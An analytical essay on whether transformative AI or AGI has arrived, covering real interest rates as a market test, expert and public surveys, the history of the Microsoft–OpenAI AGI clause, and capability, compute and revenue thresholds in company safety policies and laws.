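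In the simplest version, *r* = *ρ* + *γg*. Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer to have things now rather than later, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, and *γ* is how strongly they want to even out their spending over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists disagree about *γ*, and across the range that Chow and his co-authors mention, 30% growth would imply a rate between 16% and 151%. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because saving is pointless for people who do not expect to be alive, so the test cannot distinguish that fear from expectations of rapid growth.

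Government bonds whose payments rise with inflation show real interest rates directly. At the end of 2022, US ten-year and 30-year bonds of this kind both yielded 1.6%, according to an earlier post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. By 23 November 2026, the yields were 2.78% and 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). Four days earlier, an auction of ten-year bonds had produced the highest real yield since July 2002. Yields are high by recent standards, but below the record of 4.41% from January 2000 and far below 31%.

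A ten-year bond could yield less than 31% if investors expected the boom to come late or were unsure it would come. Suppose they expected ordinary growth of 2% for seven years and then 30% for three. With *γ* at 1, the ten-year yield would be about 7 percentage points higher than without the boom. If they gave that boom only a 20% chance, the yield would be about 1.1 points higher, close to the actual rise since 2022. So today's yields are inconsistent with the idea that investors are generally convinced explosive growth is near, but they could be consistent with investors seeing a one-in-five chance of it within ten years.

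AI is probably not responsible for the whole rise. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields since late February was in real rates, so fear of inflation was not the only cause. But *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds big jumps in real rates after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and after the war between the United States and Iran began, neither of which was news about AI. Real yields also move a lot in a short time. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in the ten days to 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026), which is about a quarter of the rise since 2022.

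*AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026), by the investment firm PIMCO, attributes 0.38 points of the 0.51-point rise in yields between the start of the war and late May to expectations about the Federal Reserve's interest rates. It attributes only 0.13 points to the extra return that investors demand for lending over a long period. This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies' borrowing had flooded the bond market. It is weaker evidence against the growth explanation, because investors who expected an AI boom would also expect the Federal Reserve to set higher rates. Kirchner's *What's not to like about rising bond yields?* suggests that bond investors may be somewhere between the scenarios, expecting some effect from AI but doubting how fast it will spread.

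### Whether the test works

Economists have also questioned the theory, because its simple formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which people differ. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca (2025) had earlier obtained the opposite prediction for interest rates from different assumptions. In that model, households competed to accumulate wealth before AI arrived, which could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

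Chow and his co-authors anticipated the problem of inequality. They argued that interest rates should rise even if only an elite expects to become extremely rich, because rich people's money has the most influence on bond prices. They also argued that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting, which is debatable if a small group owns the AI that does the work.

They also concede that the test fails if growth doesn't make extra money less valuable to people. This could happen if AI kept creating new things worth buying. Someone with ten times their present income might have little use for more of today's goods but would still save for a treatment that added 20 healthy years to their life. It could also happen if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects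 that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

Uncertainty about AI can lower interest rates, because a person who thinks AI might make them rich or might cost them their job could save more as a precaution. In the fuller formula from Chow and his co-authors, a wide enough spread of possible outcomes can cancel the effect of higher average growth on rates.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US bond yields around the release dates of 30 major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the simple formula, yields should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed down for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Dropping any one, two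 or three releases did not remove the pattern.

In a simple model, the average release reduced expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, investors would have cut their forecasts by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe because it is most of normal growth. The same declines could instead mean that investors thought extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely, but good news about AI progress ought to make both seem more likely.

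Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations. AI's gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. Good news about AI might also improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. They cite a study by Björkegren in which yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anybody can download. This pattern would fit the first explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

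Their main conclusion is that investors take transformative AI seriously enough that news about it affects bonds with no direct connection to the technology. But if nobody knows whether good news should raise or lower yields, the level of yields isn't a reliable forecast.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. Faster growth should raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction reduces their value further. Companies' investment plans might be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, inferred high expected growth, with a great deal of uncertainty, from the big technology firms' spending and industry forecasts. But these firms could be wrong, and each may be investing mainly because it fears losing its place to a rival.

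Bond investors could be wrong too. In their original post, Chow and his co-authors pointed out that anyone sure that transformative AI would arrive soon could profit by betting that real interest rates would rise. Real rates did rise after the end of 2022, though perhaps because of a war, tariffs and the Federal Reserve rather than AI.

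## What surveys of experts and leaders find

In published surveys, researchers do not appear to have asked experts whether transformative AI already exists. But they have asked whether AGI exists, when it will come and how much AI will change society, and the answers allow some inferences about views on transformative AI.

### Questions about the present

Cybernews, an online publication, asked the question most directly in a survey of 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Astra's launch. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible.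 Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed.

About 23 respondents said that AGI had arrived. Even if the respondents were a random sample of all AI researchers, the true share who believe this could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%. Playtech warns that the results do not represent a consensus of the whole field.

The 22.3% is also not the probability that AGI exists. Two researchers could agree about everything Astra can do and still answer differently if one took "well-trained" to mean a recent graduate and the other a specialist with ten years' experience. A larger share of the researchers, 26.2%, said that recursive self-improvement already existed. The survey described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human involvement.

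An informal poll in an online community run by the research firm Gartner produced a similar figure. In *Is your organization actively using AI code generation*, 18% of respondents said that AI had already passed the AGI line, and 45% chose "almost". But choosing the only plain "no" meant agreeing that AGI must be autonomous, embodied or conscious. Someone who thought that current models just make too many mistakes had no suitable answer, so the poll is a poor measure of how many people reject the claim.

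The closest evidence on transformative AI comes from a survey question about AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to compare technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

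Levels 9 and 10 roughly correspond to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which also uses agriculture as a benchmark. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching Level 10, or 35% together. An expert who believed that AI had already had such an effect would have answered close to 100%, so at most about a third of the panel can have believed this. The true share was probably far smaller, because the average would also be 35% if every expert had answered 35%.

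Forecasts had risen slightly since the panel first answered the question in summer 2025. Among those who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Of these participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

### When experts expect AGI

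The same survey asked whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform an employee at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks that such employees do. Its performance is compared with that of people in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This bar is high enough that a system that beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but only an average architect would fail, as would an unreleased model, however capable.

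The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. News reports often give only the 2050 date, which makes AGI sound likelier by then than the panel thinks.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
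|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the chance passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is only illustrative, because it combines medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 90%, 80% and 20%, and the chance that it would come by 2050, if it came at all, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The two medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 18%, 40% and 18%, so the median chance of AGI by 2050 is 18%. Without the individual answers, we can't tell how far the panel's true median is from 40%.

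The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

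Metaculus takes predictions from anyone who registers, and it updates its forecasts continually. On 26 July 2026, it listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). The second question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions, which may explain much of the four-year gap.

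Two older surveys covered related questions. In autumn 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked 231 technology experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of these, 45% called it likely and 49% unlikely. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people to accompany a study that 24 experienced researchers carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

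Sceptics still cite the AAAI result, but it is about a method and doesn't show when respondents expected AGI. A respondent who doubted that method could still have expected a new approach to produce AGI within three years. It is also unclear which of today's systems count as scaled-up versions of what existed in 2024, since developers have added new kinds of training, memory and tools as well as more computing power. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. That may mean researchers have become less sceptical since the AAAI survey, but the samples and questions are too different to prove it.

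### How wording changes the answer

The most striking effect of wording appears in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that people could automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than the equivalent date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks that differences in the definitions and questions contributed. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something like writing a report, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge.

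| Survey | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
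| AI Impacts | People can automate every occupation | 2098 |

Someone could cite one row to claim that experts expect AGI soon and another to claim that they expect it in the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute even describes its own AGI question in two ways. In a note to its results, the question is when a commercial system will outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, the threshold in its other description.

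The panel also had to correct its account of an earlier question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. It had reported the answers as the probability of a "rapid" scenario. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Someone who was certain that progress would be slower, but expected 20% of their colleagues to call it rapid anyway, would answer 20% despite putting the probability at zero. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* record, but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings.

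The AGI question avoids that error because panelists estimate the probability of a definite event, a majority vote. But they are still partly forecasting other people's opinions. A panelist who thought Astra already met the definition might give a date of 2035 because they expected their colleagues to be slow to agree. The same is true of Elon University's question about scientific consensus. Both questions are useful for predicting when the argument will end, which could be long after AGI arrives.

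### Who answers and when

Only one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and those with strong views may have been more willing to take the survey. Suppose 20% of researchers expected AGI very soon and were twice as likely as the others to reply. They would then make up a third of the respondents, and sending more invitations would not correct this.

The survey may also be biased in the other direction. The researchers who ran it believe it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find respondents. It therefore probably missed many people who had seen the strongest unreleased models. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader but less technical. The 277 experts in its second wave included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks (*Wave 2*, 2025). That mix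 is better suited to questions about AI's effects than to judging whether a model can do research.

The age of the results is a more serious problem in a field that changes this fast. AI Impacts' results were more than 18 months old when they appeared, and headlines in September 2026 presented opinions from before GPT-5 as if they were new. Between its 2023 and 2024 surveys, the expected date for machines that do every task had moved five years earlier. If that pace had continued, a survey at the end of 2026 would give a date of about 2032, though only an actual survey could confirm this.

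Newer reports can also reuse old data. Stanford University's 2026 report on AI said that 73% of experts expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23% of US adults. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* pointed out that the figures came from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Pew counted people as experts if their work related to AI, they lived in the United States and they had written or presented something for an AI conference in 2023 or 2024.

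Even the panel's spring 2026 survey came before Astra and the mathematical proofs. The Cybernews survey came after Astra and overlapped with OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, but it ended six weeks before the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies another problem, anchoring, which is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has already seen. Researchers who know that the last survey's estimate was 2047 may start from that date and adjust too little. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, does not prevent anchoring, but it does show whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

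### How past forecasts compare with events

So far, the panel has mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). If the chance were the same every year, that would imply only about 7% by the end of 2026. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would satisfy any ordinary reading of the question, although the Clay Institute has not yet accepted the proof.

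One surprise proves little, since events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14. But the panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR's chart already showed 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody can tell how far the forecasts fell short, because METR's tasks became too easy to give reliable measurements.

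Experts in the same survey gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about ten months even at the pace METR first reported, which was one doubling every seven months. The median expert must therefore have expected progress to slow sharply, or wanted to allow for that possibility.

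These misses are a reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, though it is unclear by how much. The panel underestimated progress in mathematics and software, where a program can check the answers, but its definition of AGI covers all desk work, including occupations in which AI has improved much less. A forecaster who was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis could still be right that no system will outperform nine in ten human resources managers by 2040.

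Bold claims have also come later than some people expected. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as "no" eight months before Brockman's remarks about Astra.

Superforecasters' record has limited relevance to forecasts for 2047, because it concerns events less than a year ahead and nobody has comparable evidence about such distant forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that, in research by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. It also reports that in September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting contest for the first time, with other AI systems second and fifth.

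### Executives, foreign-policy experts and voters

A reported 25% of executives surveyed by the consulting firm Deloitte said that AI was having a transformative effect on their own organisation. They were using the word in its business sense, in which an insurer that now handles most claims with AI might reasonably call itself transformed even if the world economy had not changed. Executives who approved the spending also have a reason to think it worked, and McKinsey's figures show that most firms cannot yet find any effect on their profits.

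The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected from AI by 2035. Brandt and Segal report the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, to keep up with AI. More than 80% expected international governance to be fragmented, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. The experts were split on who would be able to develop the most advanced AI, with 46% expecting only a few actors and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups.

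These experts know a lot about how governments behave, so their pessimism about institutions deserves attention whether or not AGI has arrived. Their disagreement about who will be able to build advanced AI is less informative, because the answer depends mainly on future computing costs and technical advances, which are outside their field.

Voters expect AI to bring a large change, but most have not noticed one. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes a poll of 1,004 registered US voters taken between 28 February and 2 March 2026. In it, 53% thought AI would change how people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. Also, 53% said AI was not very useful or not at all useful in their daily lives, and only 12% called it very useful. If transformative AI is defined by its impact, this is evidence against its arrival, because a transformation comparable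 to the industrial revolution should eventually be obvious to most people. But the poll was taken six months before Astra, and AI can affect people in a hospital or a warehouse even if they don't use it.

### Whose opinion counts as evidence

A survey answer, like an executive's claim, is evidence that transformative AI has arrived only if the person would probably have answered differently had the facts been different. If the criterion is capability, the person needs recent experience of the best systems and some way of judging their work. A structural engineer who has checked 50 designs by Astra can say more about AI in structural engineering than a professor of machine learning who last tried a model in 2024. The professor may know better why the model fails and whether the next one is likely to. If the criterion is impact, the best people to ask are those who study output, employment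 and how firms work, even if they could not explain how a language model is trained.

Seniority is a poor substitute for this kind of knowledge. In a 2026 survey of 111 national-security practitioners and policymakers, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development. A speaker in Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* was surprised to find more agreement among them than among biologists in general, people who build biological AI models, or people with laboratory experience. The 70% figure could reflect classified evidence the security officials had seen, or briefings they had all heard.

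Shared sources of information also limit how much a large survey can add. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average opinion is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, the average opinion of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey would be as accurate as that of about nine independent researchers, and the average for the 1,580 in the AI Impacts survey would be as accurate as that of about ten. The true correlation is unknown, but most AI researchers read the same papers, use the same public models and follow the same news.

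Researchers could therefore learn more by surveying fewer people in more depth. They could give specialists in 50 occupations several weeks with the newest system, have them grade work without telling them whether the system or a person produced it, and then ask whether the system meets a stated definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute already has such a definition, and it can score its forecast only by asking its panel whether AGI exists. It could ask the panel every year, starting now, and publish the share who say yes.

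## Contracts, laws and company rules that depend on a threshold

Experts lose nothing by disagreeing about AGI in a survey, but for almost seven years a finding that AGI had arrived could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's newest technology and, later, its share of OpenAI's revenue.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The licence did not cover AGI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract became public only as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it defines AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI said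 the six members of its non-profit board would decide when it had reached AGI.

Some Microsoft executives thought the clause arbitrary and unenforceable. Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI. Court documents that GeekWire examined support this. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models.

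A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

This test was more exact than the charter's definition, but it measured earnings rather than ability, so a popular product of modest ability could pass it and a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away could fail. If the test followed what investors were owed, the standard for AGI would also have risen over time for reasons unrelated to AI. California Insider reports that Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion was $92 billion, rising with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. After four such increases, the target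 would be $92 billion × 1.2⁴, or about $191 billion before inflation.

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and Microsoft wanted to be rid of the clause. In a joint statement that October, the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its exclusive rights would end with AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would end once the panel had verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

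In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a second joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later the companies dropped the AGI trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

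| Terms | Who decides | Test of AGI | What a finding of AGI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | The charter's definition | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | A contractual definition, not given in the statement | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to research end |
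| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing; payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 |

### Why the clause failed

The definition would have been hard to apply even if both sides had acted in good faith, because "most" economically valuable work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. The profit test avoided this ambiguity only by measuring money instead of the work AI could do.

OpenAI also had an interest in the decision. Before October 2025, it alone could decide that it had reached AGI, which observers saw as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune (2025) describes both concerns). A panel was an improvement, but it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the joint statement did not explain who would choose its members. The choice of members could have determined the panel's decision. From the researchers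 in the Cybernews survey, someone could have picked five who all thought AGI already existed, or five who all denied it. A panel of five drawn at random from those researchers would have had a majority for AGI only about 8% of the time.

A verdict from the panel that OpenAI had reached AGI would have stopped payments to Microsoft of about $4 billion a year. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts those payments at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which was more than $20 billion in 2025. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and would have recovered some of the money through its shares, but on a simple calculation it would still have been about $2.9 billion a year worse off. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* called the panel "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

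In his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, Musk asked a court to find that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, but he withdrew the suit that June. At the 2026 trial of his later suit, the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and limited them to deciding whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to The Information. So no court has ruled on what AGI is or whether it exists.

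The two chief executives also seemed to have doubts about the term. The Decoder notes that Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed an agreement that depended on it.

Fixed dates solved the commercial problem. Both companies can now plan for 2030 and 2032, and OpenAI can sell through other cloud providers, such as Amazon, which had planned to invest $50 billion in it. Sources suggests that OpenAI cared more about access to additional computing power than about what AGI meant. But the 2019 clause was also meant to serve the public by leaving the most powerful systems under the control of a non-profit board instead of an investor, and fixed dates don't do that. If OpenAI built a system in 2027 that met everyone's definition of AGI, Microsoft could use it commercially for another five years.

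### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The aim is to prevent a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical condition for this would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

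OpenAI has not announced any such agreement. It came closest in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, later testified that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic. The talks did not lead to a merger, and there is no public evidence that the charter's promise prompted them.

OpenAI would decide whether Google DeepMind is value-aligned and whether its chances are better than even, so it could reject an argument that the condition is nearly met based on the dates Demis Hassabis has suggested for AGI. It could also reply that it expects to reach AGI first. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can reach it "before" OpenAI, and the promise can never take effect. The promise has the same faults as the Microsoft clause, and no other company has a contractual right to enforce it.

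### Narrower thresholds

Most current rules depend on a specific dangerous ability, the computing power used in training or the size of the developer, and do not use the word AGI.

| Threshold | Who measures it | How a developer could avoid it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The developer | Test the model with weak tools, or rewrite the threshold | After testing, often close to release |
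| Training compute (EU AI Act) | The developer, subject to the European Commission | Train a smaller model and use more compute when running it | Before or during training |
| Revenue (Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53) | Accountants | Delay selling products | In California, the year after the revenue comes in |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It also requires them during the development of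 a Critical model, and the 2025 text called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra found two previously unknown flaws during testing and used them in an attack. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. Axios reported that it limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Reaching the highest level therefore restricted who could use some of Astra's abilities but did not stop the launch.

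This threshold has worked better than the AGI clause in one respect, because OpenAI did declare that its own model had crossed it, even though doing so put the company at some disadvantage. But outsiders had to trust the company about when that happened. OpenAI can also change the list of dangers. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with the risk in other ways.

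Anthropic has comparable levels for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research. In June 2026 its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. These two statements leave unclear how much more help a model would have to give to cross it.

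Two companies with identical models could reach opposite conclusions about whether to act if they word their thresholds for AI research differently. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its upper threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that effective training compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was growth of about 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement could require progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the baselines were comparable, that rate would be close to Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's.

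The EU AI Act uses a number that is easier to check. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That total is commonly estimated as about six times the number of parameters times the number of units of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion units of text comes to 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model trained with less computation if it considers that model equally capable.

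Compute has the advantage that a developer knows it before anyone has seen what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to ability. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. A rule that treats GPT-4 and Astra alike cannot mark the point when AI becomes transformative. It also becomes less accurate as developers get more from the same training or let a model spend longer on each answer.

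A developer's revenue is an even less direct measure of what its models can do. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, both use revenue thresholds. In California, the heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework, explain how they apply it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

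A revenue test is meant to spare small firms, and auditors can check revenue far more easily than whether a model could help to build a weapon. But a laboratory can be dangerous before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI, said in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. If it kept to that plan and earned nothing before then, a revenue test would not cover it until the year after it started selling the system the law was meant to control.

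### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky described the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If an AI system gains a particular dangerous ability, the developer must either have particular protections in place or delay release or further development until it does. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must first show that users can't easily get round its refusals and that thieves can't easily copy the model.

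The best argument for such commitments is that people can agree to them without agreeing about the future. Someone who thinks no language model will ever help to make a weapon gives up little by agreeing, since they should expect the condition never to be met, and someone who expects it next year gets protection. A developer also avoids paying for expensive security years before it needs it, and has a reason to start building the tests now. Some experts think AGI is here and others expect it in 2050, so such commitments have a considerable advantage over a plan that requires everyone to accept the same date.

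One objection is that a developer may not notice when the condition has been met. Another is that a list of conditions covers only dangers that somebody foresaw, so a developer could pass every test for weapons and hacking while society changed in ways nobody had tested for. Companies may also come to treat everything below a threshold as safe, although a model just below it may barely differ from one just above it.

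The most serious objection is that a developer has the strongest incentive to break a promise to stop when its model is valuable and its rivals are close behind. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

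Anthropic's reasoning deserves some weight. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the danger may be greater than if nobody had stopped. But if Anthropic was prepared to pause only with a comfortable lead, it could have made that a condition from the start. The revised rule also depends on facts about competitors' unreleased models, which neither Anthropic nor the public can know with confidence. And the promise no longer applies in a close race, when a company is most likely to cut corners.

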